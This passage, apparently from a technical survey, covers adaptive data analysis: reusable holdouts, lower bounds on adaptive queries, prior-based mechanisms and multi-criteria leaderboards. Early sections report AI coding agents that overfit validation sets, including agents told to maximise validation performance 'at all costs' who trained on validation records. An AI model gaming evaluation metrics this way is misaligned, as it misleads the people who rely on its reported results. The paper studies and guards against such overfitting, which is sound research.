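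A second experiment gives a guarantee for the explorer itself. After each submission, the explorer received one bit instead of a score, showing whether the model was the best so far. This is a stricter version of the Ladder, and the proof counts transcripts in the same way. With 50 submissions, at most 7 improvements and 5,000 records, the margin is 2.4 points for the first model and 4.7 for the last. A sharper bound for accuracies far from 50% reduces these margins by up to half. On all eight data sets, the explorer did as well with one bit as with full scores, or slightly better.

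Bertran and colleagues also tried to make the method fail by telling agents to maximise validation performance at all costs and giving them direct access to the validation records. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, validation performance was more than 10% better than performance on separate data. The reproducer, now with 128 tokens, failed to match the explorer at every one of these 38 checkpoints and at only 6 of the other 64. However, these agents overfitted mainly by training on the validation records, whereas the hardness theorems concern analysts who see only answers to queries. The test does not show whether short prompts would also expose an agent that overfitted through scores alone.

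The bounds also assume that the agent knows nothing about the validation set beyond the prompt or the bits. But the study includes CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and the language model may have seen their images or labels in training. Bertran and colleagues did not allow pretrained models on tasks such as ImageNet, and they suggest repeating the work on data collected after the language model was trained.

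In September 2026, a much smaller validation set produced the opposite result. In *CUA-SPEEDRUN*, Aggarwal, Jang and colleagues wanted to shorten a benchmark of 107 computer tasks to 32 whose results would predict a model's score on all of them. They gave a coding agent the results of six models, let it revise its selection method, and told it the validation error after each attempt. Over 34 candidate methods, this error fell from 2.43 percentage points to 0.01, but the error on a seventh model, which the agent never saw, went from 3.90 to 4.00.

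The validation set here has six models with two scores each, one for partial and one for complete success. There are about 10²⁷ ways to choose 32 tasks out of 107, so it is easy to find a selection that matches twelve numbers. The agent also had the underlying results, so it did not have to learn them from the reported errors. The rise from 3.90 to 4.00 is evidence that nearly all of the apparent gain was false, but with a single held-out model it is not evidence that the search did harm. The case is more like the Kaggle outliers with very small test sets than an attack on a large sample.

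### Gates on adopting a model

In an automated search, a false improvement also affects later candidates, because the agent builds them on the model it has adopted. *Evidence-Gated Research* (Guo, October 2026) proposed running a statistical test before each adoption.

1. The agent fixes a candidate completely before the test reveals any of the data that will decide its fate.
2. The test compares the candidate with the current model on new records from several settings chosen beforehand, such as clean and noisy data.
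3. For each setting, it computes an e-value, a number whose average is at most 1 if the candidate is no real improvement. The probability that it ever exceeds q is then at most 1/q.
4. The agent adopts the candidate only if the smallest e-value passes a threshold, which takes account of how many candidates came before and how many of them succeeded.

In 5,000 simulated searches, on average 62% of the changes adopted by a gate that tested only on the development setting were not improvements in every setting. Guo's gate adopted no such changes. Another simulation shows the effect of reusing data. A candidate that was no better, fixed in advance, passed a test at q = 20 in 0.05% of trials. This rose to 3.8% when the agent picked the best of 64 variants on the test data and then used the same data for the decision. With new data for the decision, the rate was 0.06%.

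The guarantee depends on this supply of new data. In the main simulation, the gate used about 145 records per candidate, so 10,000 records would be enough for about 70 candidates.

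## 2024 to 2026: What unlimited computing power and randomness change

In the proofs of Hardt, Steinke and Ullman, the mechanism's computing power matters only because the analyst encrypts the queries. If the records are short, a mechanism with unlimited time can use private multiplicative weights to answer exponentially many queries. The only limits on such a mechanism come from how much information the sample contains. Between 2018 and 2026, researchers found most of these limits, which depend on the record length d, the error α and whether the mechanism may use random numbers.

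### Guaranteeing that no query overfits

The usual proof that a mechanism is accurate shows that each answer is close to the sample average and that the mechanism has post hoc generalisation. This means that, for any query q that anyone can work out from the answers, the sample average q(S) is within α of the true value q(D) with high probability.

Nissim, Smith and colleagues (2018), in *The Limits of Post-Selection Generalization*, proved that a mechanism with this property needs about √k/α² records to answer k adaptive queries to within α. This matches, up to logarithmic factors, the Gaussian mechanism's guarantee of about α⁴n² queries on n records. The bound holds for all mechanisms with the property if the records are slightly longer than k bits. For shorter records, it holds for efficient mechanisms if pseudorandom generators exist. These are efficient algorithms that stretch a short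 random string into a long one that no efficient test can tell from random bits, and they exist exactly when one-way functions do.

The earlier attacks identify nearly the whole sample, which is impossible when α is small. The mechanism can then be differentially private for all the attack's queries, and Nissim and colleagues explain that the analyst's guesses about who is in the sample are only about α better than chance. The new attack therefore uses the scores themselves as its last query.

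1. The distribution is uniform over 8n/α numbered points.
2. In each round, the analyst draws p uniformly between 0 and 1 and gives each point the value 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. Points it has already accused get 0.
3. After the answer a, it adds (a − p)(qᵢ − p) to the score of each unaccused point i, where qᵢ is the point's value. It limits a − p to the range from −10α to 10α.
4. It accuses a point when the size of its score comes close to a threshold τ, which is of order α√k, ignoring logarithms.
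5. After k rounds, the final query gives each point its score divided by τ.

The score of a point outside the sample has mean zero, because the answers do not depend on that point's values. The final query's true value is therefore close to 0.

The total score of the sample points grows steadily. If the mechanism reports sample averages and the analyst has accused nobody yet, the n sample points together gain n(a − p)² in a round. The expected gain is p(1 − p), which averages 1/6 over p. Independent noise does not change this average. The fingerprinting lemma implies that any accurate mechanism raises the total score by at least about 1/13 per round on average when α is small. After k rounds, the final query's sample average is then of order k/(nτ), or √k/(αn), which exceeds α once k is larger than about α⁴n².

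The mechanism's answers could still be right at that point, because an accurate answer need not be close to the sample average. Lyu's mechanism, for example, needs fewer than √k/α² records when k is well above 1/α⁴. The theorem therefore implies that an analyst can find queries that overfit the mechanism's sample, even though the mechanism answers them correctly.

### Methods that are safe only separately

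Combining differentially private algorithms gives a differentially private algorithm, but combining algorithms that satisfy post hoc generalisation may not preserve that property. Nissim and colleagues constructed about log n algorithms, where n is the sample size, that each satisfy it almost as strongly as possible but whose outputs together reveal the sample.

The construction uses the order of the records as a secret key. In a random sample, this order is independent of which records the sample contains. An algorithm can therefore use the order of the first m records, which has m! possible values, to encrypt the next few records. The ciphertext is independent of the set of records in the sample, so a query based on it alone overfits no more than a query fixed in advance.

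But anyone who knows the first m records also knows their order and can decrypt the next ones. One algorithm publishes a small part of the sample outright, too small to cause much overfitting. Each further output multiplies the length of the known part by a constant factor, so the known part covers the whole sample after about log n steps. If the guarantee only has to hold against efficient analysts, two algorithms are enough.

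Separately checking each tool that uses a test set is therefore not enough, unless the property checked still holds when the tools are combined, as differential privacy does.

### The limit for short records

Private multiplicative weights needs about √d·log k/α³ records. Until 2024, the best lower bounds were log k/α², which holds even for queries fixed in advance, and min(√k, √d)/α². Lyu and Talwar (2024), in *Fingerprinting Codes Meet Geometry*, proved that every mechanism needs at least about

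n = √d·log k / (α³·log(1/α))

records if its answers are accurate on both the sample and the distribution. Unlimited computing power therefore allows about exp(α³n/√d) queries and, apart from a factor of log(1/α) in the exponent, no more. For 100-bit records, α = 0.1 and a million records, private multiplicative weights achieves an exponent of about 100. The older bounds would have allowed 10,000, and the new one allows about 230, ignoring constants.

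Each record in the proof belongs to one of about log k groups and contains a string of about d bits and one of about 1/α² vectors. These vectors give the bound its dependence on α. Each query concerns one bit position and assigns a plus or minus sign to each group. The queries cover every pattern of signs, so their number is exponential in the number of groups. If the mechanism answers all of them accurately, the absolute errors for the groups must add up to at most about α. It must achieve this with only about n/log k records in each group.

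If the analyst asked all these queries at once, the mechanism could answer them from about its first log k/α² records. The analyst might identify those few records, but could not use them to build a query whose average over the whole sample is far from its true mean. The attack therefore takes about d rounds and forces the mechanism to use its records evenly.

1. The analyst scrambles the bits of all possible records with a random code that the mechanism does not know.
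2. The queries in round r reveal how to unscramble bit r, and nothing about later bits.
3. The analyst keeps a score for every possible record. When a score passes a threshold, later queries are 1 on that record, so its remaining bits stay scrambled.
4. The final query again consists of the scores, scaled and cut off at −1 and 1.

The code is random and has not yet been revealed to the mechanism, so the mechanism cannot compute it in advance, even with unlimited computing power. The proof therefore needs no cryptographic assumption. The attack succeeds only with probability of order α, so it rules out mechanisms that are almost always accurate, but not ones that fail slightly more often.

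For a fixed n, the advantage of unlimited time disappears as the record length d grows. Ignoring constants and α, exp(n/√d) falls to n² when d is about (n/(2·ln n))², or about 300,000 bits for n = 10,000.

### Accuracy on the sample and accuracy on the distribution

The factor of 1/α³ depends on requiring answers to match the sample as well as the distribution. The accuracy game does not require them to match the sample. For example, a mechanism that answers each round from a separate block of records can be accurate for the distribution even when the average over all its records is inaccurate.

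For mechanisms that only have to be accurate on the distribution, Lyu and Talwar proved a bound of √d·log k/(α²·log(1/α)), which is lower by a factor of 1/α. In the example with a million records, this bound allows an exponent of about 2,300 instead of 230. They left open which value is correct. The two bounds agree at a constant error, so the question matters only for precise estimates.

For long records, they obtained a bound of about √k/α, again only for accuracy on the distribution, using an attack with about α²k rounds of 1/α² queries each. They called it an important open question whether this bound could be raised to √k/α². As Cohen and Stemmer describe it, Lyu's mechanism shows that the bound cannot be raised that far when k is large.

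### Mechanisms without random numbers

All the mechanisms described so far that answer about n² queries on long records use random numbers, either as noise or to choose a subsample. A deterministic mechanism gives the same answer whenever the sample, the earlier queries and the current query are the same. Plain sample averages, sample splitting and the original Ladder are deterministic.

Cohen and colleagues proved that, when records are long enough, for every deterministic mechanism some analyst with unlimited computing power can push the error above 0.1 with probability at least 9/10, using about n log n yes/no queries. Splitting the sample allows about n/log n queries at constant error, so no deterministic mechanism can improve on it by more than logarithmic factors on such records.

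The attack is easiest to follow for natural mechanisms, whose answers depend only on the query's values at the sample points. The distribution is uniform over N = 20n points. The analyst knows the mechanism's program and can run it on any dataset.

1. The analyst lists every dataset of n points that is consistent with the answers so far. At the start there are Nⁿ of them.
2. It sets aside the common points, which appear in at least 80% of the listed datasets. There are at most 1.25n common points, because each dataset has only n entries.
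3. It puts the other points in a row and considers the threshold queries. Each of these is 1 on the common points and on the first j points of the row, and 0 on the rest.
4. It simulates the mechanism's answer to every threshold query on every listed dataset. At j = 0, the true value is at most 0.0625, so accurate answers are below 0.2. At the other end of the row the query is 1 everywhere, so accurate answers are at least 0.9.
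5. It finds the j at which the majority of datasets switches from answers of at most 0.5 to answers above 0.5. It then asks one of the two queries on either side of the switch.

The two queries differ at a single point, so a natural mechanism can change its answer only on datasets that contain this point. The point is not common, so fewer than 80% of the datasets contain it. Suppose the mechanism gives the same low answer on at least 90% of the datasets before the switch. Then it still gives a low answer on more than 10% of them afterward, so no answer to the second query is shared by more than 90% of the datasets. One of the two queries is therefore certain to eliminate at least a tenth of the listed datasets, whatever the mechanism answers.

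The analyst repeats these steps until one dataset is left. The points in that dataset are the common points, so the threshold queries at the two ends of the row both equal 1 on the entire sample. A natural mechanism gives both queries the same answer, although the true value of one is at most 0.05 and the other's is 1.

For n = 10,000, removing a tenth of the datasets each time takes about 1.2 million queries. The published version of Steinke and Ullman's attack, which also works on mechanisms with noise, needs 4 × 10¹⁴ queries. Halving does not work on a mechanism that adds Gaussian noise, because a noisy answer makes some datasets less likely without eliminating any.

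In this theorem, the analyst depends on the mechanism, whereas Steinke and Ullman use a single analyst to defeat all efficient mechanisms. Cohen and colleagues point out that this dependence is unavoidable. A randomised mechanism becomes deterministic once its random numbers are drawn beforehand, so a single analyst that defeated all deterministic mechanisms in n log n queries would defeat the randomised ones too. This is impossible because randomised mechanisms can answer about n² queries.

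### Why encryption does not help here

Earlier attacks used encryption to make every efficient mechanism behave like a natural one. This fails for the halving attack because a deterministic mechanism can use the ciphertexts as a source of random numbers. If the analyst changes the query's value at a point outside the sample, the ciphertext for that point changes, and a mechanism that computes its noise from the ciphertexts may give a completely different answer.

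The earlier attacks still work when answers are randomized, because they only need the probabilities of the answers not to depend on the hidden values. The halving attack, however, needs the answer to stay the same from one threshold query to the next.

Cohen and colleagues replaced encryption with hidden locations. Each of the N points becomes a row of M possible records, and only one record in each row, at a random location, has nonzero probability. A query assigns a 0 or 1 to each of the N × M possible records. The analyst puts the intended values at the hidden locations and random bits everywhere else.

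Suppose two neighbouring threshold queries differ in row i. For every dataset that does not contain the record in row i, the analyst records whether the mechanism's answer is above or below one half. If M is far larger than the number of such datasets, this list of answers is too short to depend noticeably on most of the M entries in the row. The answers therefore have almost the same distribution whether the hidden entry is 0 or 1.

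The analyst can then choose the coin tosses for the two tables jointly, so that all these datasets almost always give matching answers to both queries. This is enough for the halving argument, which only requires comparing answers with one half.

Earlier queries reveal some information about the hidden locations. In each round, any given table is at most (N + 1)·2ᴺ times as likely as it would be if the analyst had filled it entirely with coin tosses. These factors multiply over the n log n rounds. For M to be large enough to offset them, the records must be about n² log n bits long, or about 460 billion bits for n = 10,000. A natural mechanism fails even when the records are only 18 bits long.

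The paper's first version, from July 2026, proved the result only for domains of far more extreme size or when both players could consult a shared random function. A later version removed these restrictions with a proof that Cohen and colleagues obtained using OpenAI's ChatGPT (Astra 6) and then edited and verified.

### How many random bits are needed

The attack also works on a mechanism with b private random bits. The analyst starts with all 2ᵇNⁿ pairs of a dataset and a random string, and eliminates them in the same way. The mechanism fails after about n log n + b queries. A mechanism that answers 10⁸ queries on 10,000 records of the required length needs at least about 15 million random bits. Blanc's subsampling mechanism uses about 1.3 billion, because at these sizes it picks one record at random for each query.

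Efficient analysts are much easier to resist. Cohen and colleagues proved that, if pseudorandom generators exist, an efficient deterministic mechanism that takes its randomness from the sample can answer about n² queries from any efficient analyst.

1. It splits half of the records into about √(n/2) blocks and compares the first and second halves of each block in dictionary order. The two halves are equally likely to come first, so each block gives one fair random bit.
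2. It stretches these bits with a pseudorandom generator.
3. It uses the result as the random numbers for an ordinary noisy mechanism on the other half of the sample.

An efficient analyst that defeated this mechanism could be used to distinguish pseudorandom bits from random ones. The blocks give no randomness if nearly all the records are identical, so the mechanism checks whether one record makes up at least 95% of the half it uses for random bits. If one does, the mechanism answers every query with the query's value at that record.

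For 10,000 records, this method extracts only 70 bits. An analyst with unlimited time could try every 70-bit string, but real analysts have limited time. The result for deterministic mechanisms is therefore no reason to avoid pseudorandom noise in practice.

Short transcripts also help deterministic mechanisms. A noiseless version of multiplicative weights makes about d corrections at constant error, so there are about kᵈ possible transcripts, up to logarithms in the exponent. By the counting argument used for the Ladder, about d·log k records are enough, so a sample of n records allows about exp(n/d) queries.

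The table gives the number of adaptive queries possible at a small constant error, leaving out constants and logarithmic factors. The limits for efficient mechanisms hold if one-way functions exist.

| Mechanism | Analyst | Record length d | Queries possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficient, randomised | Efficient or unbounded | At least a small power of n | n² |
| Unbounded, randomised | Unbounded | Well below n² | exp(n/√d) |
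| Unbounded, randomised | Efficient or unbounded | n² or more | n² |
| Efficient, deterministic | Efficient | At least a small power of n | n² |
| Unbounded, deterministic | Unbounded | Well below n | At least exp(n/d) |
| Unbounded, deterministic | Unbounded | n² or more | n |

### Samples with correlated records

All these limits assume that the n records are independent. Records in a test set are often correlated, for example when many come from the same person. *Tight Bounds for Answering Adaptively Chosen Concentrated Queries* (2025) shows that correlation can lower the number of queries that can be answered accurately from about n² to about n.

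Some restriction on the queries is necessary, because correlation can make even one query impossible to answer. Suppose the analyst chooses one of two distributions. Both return a sample of all ½s half the time. The rest of the time, one returns all 0s and the other returns all 1s. A mechanism that receives all ½s cannot tell whether the true average is 1/4 or 3/4.

The usual restriction, which Raef Bassily and Yoav Freund introduced in 2016, is to allow only concentrated queries. A query is concentrated if its average on a fresh sample is within a margin w of its true value, except with probability γ. The sample averages would therefore be accurate if the analyst fixed all the queries in advance. For independent records, Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin w of about 1/√n, up to logarithmic factors.

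In the adaptive case, even with a margin this small, a mechanism that adds independent noise to sample averages can answer only about n queries. The hard distribution divides the possible records into 1/w groups. Each sample contains one record from each group, repeated wn times. With n = 10,000 and w = 0.01, the sample has 100 different records, each repeated 100 times.

Each query in the attack is nonzero in only one group, so its sample average always lies between 0 and w, which makes the query concentrated. The answers still give information about which record the sample contains, and the analyst recovers the sample by keeping scores. The limit of about 10,000 queries matches the n² limit for a sample of 100 independent records.

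The probability γ also matters, because the mechanism can make a large error within 1/γ queries even if the analyst does not adapt to any answer. Suppose the distribution is uniform over 1/γ samples with no records in common, and the analyst asks, for each sample, what share of the data belongs to it. Every true answer is γ, but when the query is about the sample that the mechanism holds, the sample average is 1.

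When γ is at most about 1/n, a noise-adding mechanism achieves the limit of n queries, up to logarithmic factors. The impossibility proof covers only noise-adding mechanisms, so another kind of mechanism might answer more queries on correlated data.

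## 2026: An efficient method for distributions close to a known one

The limits described so far hold because a mechanism must be accurate for every distribution, including the artificial ones in the hardness proofs. Huh studied efficient mechanisms for the case where the unknown distribution D is reasonably close to a known distribution P, which he calls the prior. In that case, the sample size has to grow only with log k, even if the analyst is fully adaptive.

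### Density relative to a prior

The distribution D is λ-dense relative to P if, for every record z,

D(z) ≤ P(z)/λ.

With λ = 1 the two distributions are identical, and with λ = 1/2 no record is more than twice as likely under D as under P. For example, if a hospital uses an unknown rule to select records from a known population, and keeps at least a tenth of them on average, the distribution of kept records is 1/10-dense. The mechanism needs an efficient program that draws records from P and a lower bound on λ, but it doesn't need the hospital's rule.

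Under this condition, Huh's mechanism answers k adaptive yes/no queries to within α from a sample of order

log(k/α) / (λα⁴),

plus a smaller term for the failure probability. Its running time is polynomial in d, k, 1/α and 1/λ. The record length d does not appear in the sample size at all, whereas private multiplicative weights needs a sample that grows with √d. The log k is unavoidable, because Huh shows that even queries fixed in advance can require order log k/α² records when D is 2/3-dense. Whether α⁻⁴ can come down to α⁻² is open.

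### Labelled data with a known source of features

In the case closest to estimating a classifier's risk, the features x come from a known source and only the labels are unknown. Let P draw x from that source and toss a fair coin for the label. If the correct label of x is g(x), the record (x, g(x)) is twice as likely under D as under P, and a record with the wrong label has probability 0 under D. So D is 1/2-dense, however complicated g is. D is still 1/2-dense if the labels are noisy, since no label can have a conditional probability above 1.

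Huh gives experimental designs and simulations as examples of settings where a known process generates the features and the outcomes are unknown. With m classes instead of two, a uniformly random label gives a density of 1/m, so the sample bound grows in proportion to m.

### Answering from a list of past queries

Let w(z) = D(z)/P(z). The average of a query q over D equals the average of w(z)·q(z) over P, so a mechanism that knew w could answer every query by drawing records from P. Huh's mechanism builds an estimate ŵ of this function, which starts at 0 for every record. Queries take the values −1 and 1 here. For each one, the mechanism does the following:

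1. It draws new records from P and uses them to estimate the average of ŵ(z)·q(z) to within α/8.
2. It compares this estimate with the sample average q(S).
3. If the two differ by at most α/2, it returns the estimate.
4. Otherwise it returns q(S), rounded to the nearest multiple of α/2, and corrects ŵ. It adds (α/16)·q if the estimate was too low and subtracts (α/16)·q if it was too high.

The function ŵ is therefore a short list of past queries, each with a plus or minus sign. To answer a new query, the mechanism only has to draw records from P and estimate how often the new query agrees with each query on the list. Hoeffding's inequality gives the number of draws needed, which doesn't depend on the number of possible records, 2ᵈ. Private multiplicative weights has to rescale a weight for every possible record.

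Let the query for a classifier f be 1 where f is wrong and −1 where it is right, so that an error of α in the answer is an error of α/2 in the risk. With two classes, the product of the queries for f and f′ is 1 where the classifiers agree and −1 where they disagree, whatever the label is. So the mechanism can estimate the risk of a new classifier from its agreement with earlier classifiers on unlabelled records.

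The majority-vote attack fails against this mechanism. While the list is empty, every estimate is 0, which means a risk of 50%. On 10,000 records, the sample risk of a random classifier is typically within half a percentage point of 50%. With a margin of 10 points, the mechanism tolerates a difference of 5 points, so it reports exactly 50% every time, and the analyst can't use the scores to decide which classifiers to flip.

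### Why the list stays short

The proof measures the distance between ŵ and w by the average of (ŵ − w)² over P. At the start, ŵ is 0, so the distance is the average of w². This is at most 1/λ, because w never exceeds 1/λ and its average is 1.

A correction happens only when the estimate is more than α/2 away from q(S). The estimate itself may be off by α/8, and q(S) may differ from q(D) by another α/8. That leaves a gap of more than α/4 between q(D) and the answer that ŵ implies, and the mechanism knows the gap's direction. Adding or subtracting (α/16)·q then lowers the distance by at least

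2·(α/16)·(α/4) − (α/16)² = 7α²/256.

The distance can't fall below 0, so there are at most about 37/(λα²) corrections, regardless of k. Huh caps the list at roughly 128/(λα²), which allows for distributions that are only approximately dense.

The argument uses density only to bound the average of w², and Huh states the theorem in this more general form. This matters when there are many classes. When the source of features is known, the average of w² equals the average of 1/p, where p is the probability that the prior gives to the correct label. If the prior draws labels uniformly from 1,000 classes, this average is 1,000. Drawing them from an existing model's predictions could make it much smaller, as long as the model rarely gives the correct label a tiny probability.

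### Accuracy without added noise

The calculation above assumed that q(S) stays close to q(D) even though the analyst is adaptive. Huh proves this by counting transcripts, as Blum and Hardt did for the Ladder.

Suppose all the random choices of the analyst and the mechanism are fixed in advance. In a round without a correction, the answer then depends only on the list and the random draws from P, so it can be recomputed without the sample. The whole exchange can therefore be replayed from a transcript that records only the rounds with corrections and the rounded answer and sign in each. The rounding in step 4 keeps the number of possible answers small, and with at most K corrections there are at most (24k/α)ᴷ transcripts. The rest of the proof is the same as for the Ladder.

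The mechanism is not differentially private, because it releases rounded sample averages. Huh proves a weaker protection, against an analyst who tries to write a description that fits exactly one record in the sample. The proof bounds the analyst's chance of success by the chance without any answers times the number of possible transcripts. For a million risk estimates with a margin of 10 points, the published constants give about 10⁵¹⁷⁰⁰ transcripts, so the bound is below 1 only if the chance without any answers is below about 10⁻⁵¹⁷⁰⁰.

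### How large the sample has to be

Because of the same constants, the accuracy guarantee requires many records. The table shows how many are needed to estimate k risks to within 10 percentage points with 95% confidence, when the source of features is known and there are two classes. The last column uses Jung and colleagues' formula for the Gaussian mechanism, which needs no prior.

| Queries k | Huh's mechanism | Gaussian mechanism |
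|---|---|---|
| 10⁶ | 380 million | 10 million |
| 10⁹ | 520 million | 370 million |
| 10¹² | 660 million | 13 billion |

Huh's mechanism needs the smaller sample only when there are more than about two billion queries. Capping the list at 37/(λα²) instead of 128/(λα²) would cut the sample sizes in its column by a factor of about 3.5, but they would still be far larger than ordinary test sets.

The running time is polynomial but very large. For a million queries, the published algorithm draws about 2 × 10¹⁷ records from P per query. Most of that comes from a loose bound that adds the errors of up to k stored queries separately. Applying Hoeffding's inequality to the whole sum would reduce this to about 370 million draws, and the mechanism may have to evaluate 6,400 stored classifiers on each one.

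### Why the hard distribution is not dense

These results don't contradict the n² limit, because the distribution in the hardness proofs is extremely far from any prior the mechanism could use. Steinke and Ullman's attack uses the uniform distribution over 2000n records (i, skᵢ), where skᵢ is the secret key of point i and consists of b random bits.

The natural prior picks i at random and then a random key, so each pair has probability 1/(2000n·2ᵇ). D gives each of its 2000n records probability 1/(2000n), which is 2ᵇ times as much, so the density λ is 2⁻ᵇ. For 128-bit keys, the factor 1/λ in Huh's sample bound is about 3 × 10³⁸.

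A better prior wouldn't help. Summing D(z) ≤ P(z)/λ over the 2000n real records shows that λ is at most the total probability P gives them. If P is fixed before the analyst draws the keys, that total is 2⁻ᵇ on average, because each key is equally likely to be any of 2ᵇ strings. Making the program that generates the keys public, as in the balanced attack of Nissim and colleagues, doesn't help either, because running it again produces different keys.

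The density condition is also consistent with Hardt and Ullman's requirement that d grow faster than log n. If b were a constant times log n, 1/λ would be a fixed power of n. Once b grows faster than log n, 1/λ outgrows every power of n and Huh's guarantee is vacuous.

### When the source of records is not known exactly

Nobody has a program that samples from the exact distribution of natural images or text. Recht and colleagues repeated ImageNet's original procedure and still did not reproduce its distribution exactly.

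Small errors in a prior multiply across the attributes of a record. Suppose a record has 100 independent yes/no attributes, and the prior gives each a probability of 50% when the true probability is 60%. The most likely record is then 1.2¹⁰⁰, or about 80 million, times as likely under D as under P. The weaker condition, on the average of w², is much easier to meet, because that average is 1.04¹⁰⁰, or about 50. With 1,000 such attributes, though, the average is about 10¹⁷.

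Huh relaxes the condition further, so that some dense distribution need only match D's average to within α/16 on every query the analyst might ask. If the queries depend only on attributes that the prior describes correctly, its errors on other attributes do no harm. But the condition is hard to check because it also covers queries the analyst would have asked had the answers been different.

A large pool of unlabelled records can't fully replace a known source. Suppose the mechanism has m unlabelled records in addition to its n labelled ones. In the worst case, all labels are known to be 0, so they add no information, and the mechanism has m + n records from Steinke and Ullman's distribution. By their theorem, it fails after order (m + n)² queries if one-way functions exist. A pool of a million photographs could therefore raise the worst-case limit for a small test set to about 10¹² queries,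 ignoring constants, while a known source removes the limit.

### The earlier version for queries fixed in advance

Hardt and Rothblum (2010), in *A Multiplicative Weights Mechanism for Privacy-Preserving Data Analysis*, had already looked for distributions on which their algorithm could run fast. They required that no record have a probability above some small ξ. This condition is equivalent to having density λ = 1/(ξ·2ᵈ) relative to the uniform distribution over all 2ᵈ records.

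The efficient variant picks a random subset of the possible records and runs private multiplicative weights on that subset. The subset needs about 4·ln(k/β)/(λα²) records, where β is the failure probability. For λ = 1/2, a million queries, α = 0.1 and β = 0.05, that is about 13,000 records instead of all 2ᵈ. This works because discarding each record of a uniform sample with a suitable probability would leave a sample from D. The mechanism has no information about which records to discard, but some set of weights on the subset gives nearly the right answers, and the corrections move the mechanism's weights towards it.

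That argument holds for queries that don't depend on the subset, so the variant is accurate only when the analyst fixes the queries in advance. An analyst who worked out the subset from the answers could ask a query that is 1 on the subset and 0 elsewhere. Every set of weights on the subset gives the answer 1, although the true answer is close to 0, so no correction can fix the error. If the analyst keeps asking, the mechanism uses up its allowance of corrections and stops. Huh's mechanism avoids the problem by drawing new records from P for every query.

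Hardt and Rothblum thought the restriction reasonable, since the sample itself isn't guaranteed to give good answers to adaptive queries. Their variant remains differentially private even on data that violate the smoothness assumption. *Smoothed Analysis of Online and Differentially Private Learning* (2020) later used a similar condition to answer a class of queries at once, again with differential privacy. In that setting, the relative entropy between the data and the uniform starting estimate is at most ln(1/λ), compared with up to d·ln 2 in general.

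Hardt and Rothblum also observed that the databases in existing hardness results contained cryptographic material and were far from smooth. They called such databases arguably unnatural. Four years later, the first hardness theorem for adaptive queries used the same kind of data.

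## 2026: Leaderboards that score models on several criteria

Leaderboard accuracy avoids the n² limit without knowledge of the distribution, because the leaderboard reports a new score only when a submission clearly beats the previous best. But many leaderboards now score models on several criteria, such as mathematics, coding and safety, and a model with an unremarkable average may be the best for some users. Allouah and Duchi proved that the advantage of leaderboard accuracy shrinks as the number of criteria grows, and disappears at about log k criteria.

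In *Who Defines "Best"?*, Jung, Lee and colleagues (2026) built a prototype leaderboard with adjustable weights from 135,634 votes on LMArena, a site where people compare the answers of two language models. They sorted the prompts into 53 categories and found that the ranking of models varied between them. About 30% of the prompts concerned programming, so the overall ranking gives programmers' preferences a lot of weight. Users of the prototype can choose categories, set their weights and see the new ranking.

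### The weighted leaderboard problem

A model's profile is the list of its risks on the m criteria, each between 0 and 1. A weighting is a list of m nonnegative numbers that add up to 1. The model's weighted risk is the sum of its risks, each multiplied by the corresponding weight. If the criteria are separate tasks, one record contains one example from each task, so n records provide n examples per task.

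Allouah and Duchi define the problem as a game with k rounds:

1. The analyst submits a model and requests a weighting. Both may depend on all earlier answers.
2. The mechanism estimates the lowest weighted risk, under that weighting, among all the models submitted so far.

Accuracy has its usual meaning, applied to these k estimates. The analyst here represents both the developers who submit models and the users who ask for rankings. With one criterion, the definition reduces to leaderboard accuracy.

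Some leaderboards publish more than this, such as each model's score on every task. Anyone can compute the weighted answers from such scores if they are accurate, so publishing accurate scores takes at least as much data as publishing accurate weighted answers.

### Frontier capacity

The Ladder works because a single score can improve by a clear margin only a limited number of times. With several criteria, the limit depends on how many profiles can become the best in succession. Allouah and Duchi give an example with two criteria and three models, which arrive in the order shown.

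| Profile | Weighted risk with equal weights | Weighted risk with all weight on the second criterion |
|---|---|---|
| (0.1, 0.9) | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| (0.4, 0.4) | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| (0.9, 0.1) | 0.5 | 0.1 |

With equal weights, the model at (0.4, 0.4) beats its predecessor by 0.1. The model at (0.9, 0.1) does not improve on the best average, but it beats both earlier models by at least 0.3 on the second criterion alone. Each new model therefore beats all earlier ones by at least 0.1 under some weighting.

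The frontier capacity at margin γ is the length of the longest sequence of profiles in which every profile after the first has a weighting under which it beats all the earlier ones by at least γ. With one criterion and a margin of 0.1, the capacity is 11, since the risk can fall from 1 to 0 in ten steps. With m criteria, it is at most (1 + ⌈1/γ⌉)ᵐ and can grow exponentially with m.

To prove the exponential growth, Allouah and Duchi build profiles from subsets of the first m − 1 criteria. A profile has a risk of 1/4 on the criteria in its subset and 3/4 on the others. On the last criterion, its risk is 1/2 plus one eighth of the share of criteria in its subset, so the risk increases with the size of the subset.

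The weighting that favours a profile puts weight only on the criteria in its subset and on the last criterion. Under this weighting, any other profile does worse:

- If the other profile lacks a criterion from the subset, its risk there is higher, and this outweighs the small reduction on the last criterion.
- If it covers a criterion outside the subset, it gains nothing, because that criterion has no weight, and its risk on the last criterion is higher.

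The gap is proportional to the number of criteria on which the two subsets differ. An error-correcting code gives exponentially many subsets, any two of which differ on at least a quarter of the criteria, so the gap is at least 1/48. For 36 criteria, a computer search found 4,096 such subsets.

### From leaderboard to adaptive queries

A long sequence of this kind lets an analyst use the leaderboard to answer arbitrary statistical queries. The analyst fixes the profiles b₁, b₂, … and their weightings before the game starts, then does the following for the t-th query q, which has values between 0 and 1:

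1. Submit a model whose loss on record z is (1 − γ/2)·b + (γ/2)·q(z) for each criterion, where b is that criterion's entry in bₜ.
2. Request the weighting that belongs to bₜ.
3. Subtract the known part of the reported value, which comes from bₜ, and divide the rest by γ/2. The result is an estimate of q(D).

The query changes a model's weighted risk by at most γ/2. The new profile leads all earlier ones by at least γ, which the scaling in step 1 reduces to (1 − γ/2)·γ. After the query's effect, the lead is still at least γ(1 − γ)/2, so the new model is always the best. An accurate leaderboard must therefore report this model's risk, including the part that depends on the query. An error of α in the reported risk becomes an error of 2α/γ in the answer to the query.

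In the two-criterion example, γ is 0.1, so each loss gives the profile a weight of 0.95 and the query a weight of 0.05. Suppose the query submitted with the profile (0.9, 0.1) has a true value of 0.6. When only the second criterion counts, the model's risk is 0.095 + 0.03 = 0.125, while the earlier models have risks of at least 0.38. The leaderboard has to report about 0.125, from which the analyst recovers 0.6.

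The losses in step 1 can be any numbers between 0 and 1, but the argument also works for classifiers that are either right or wrong. In that case, each record includes extra random numbers, and whether a classifier errs depends on how they compare with the intended loss.

The single-score conversion in *Climbing a shaky ladder* allows only 1/(3α) queries because each query must lower the best risk. With several criteria, the analyst can change the weighting instead, so the number of queries can be as large as the frontier capacity.

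### How much data the leaderboard needs

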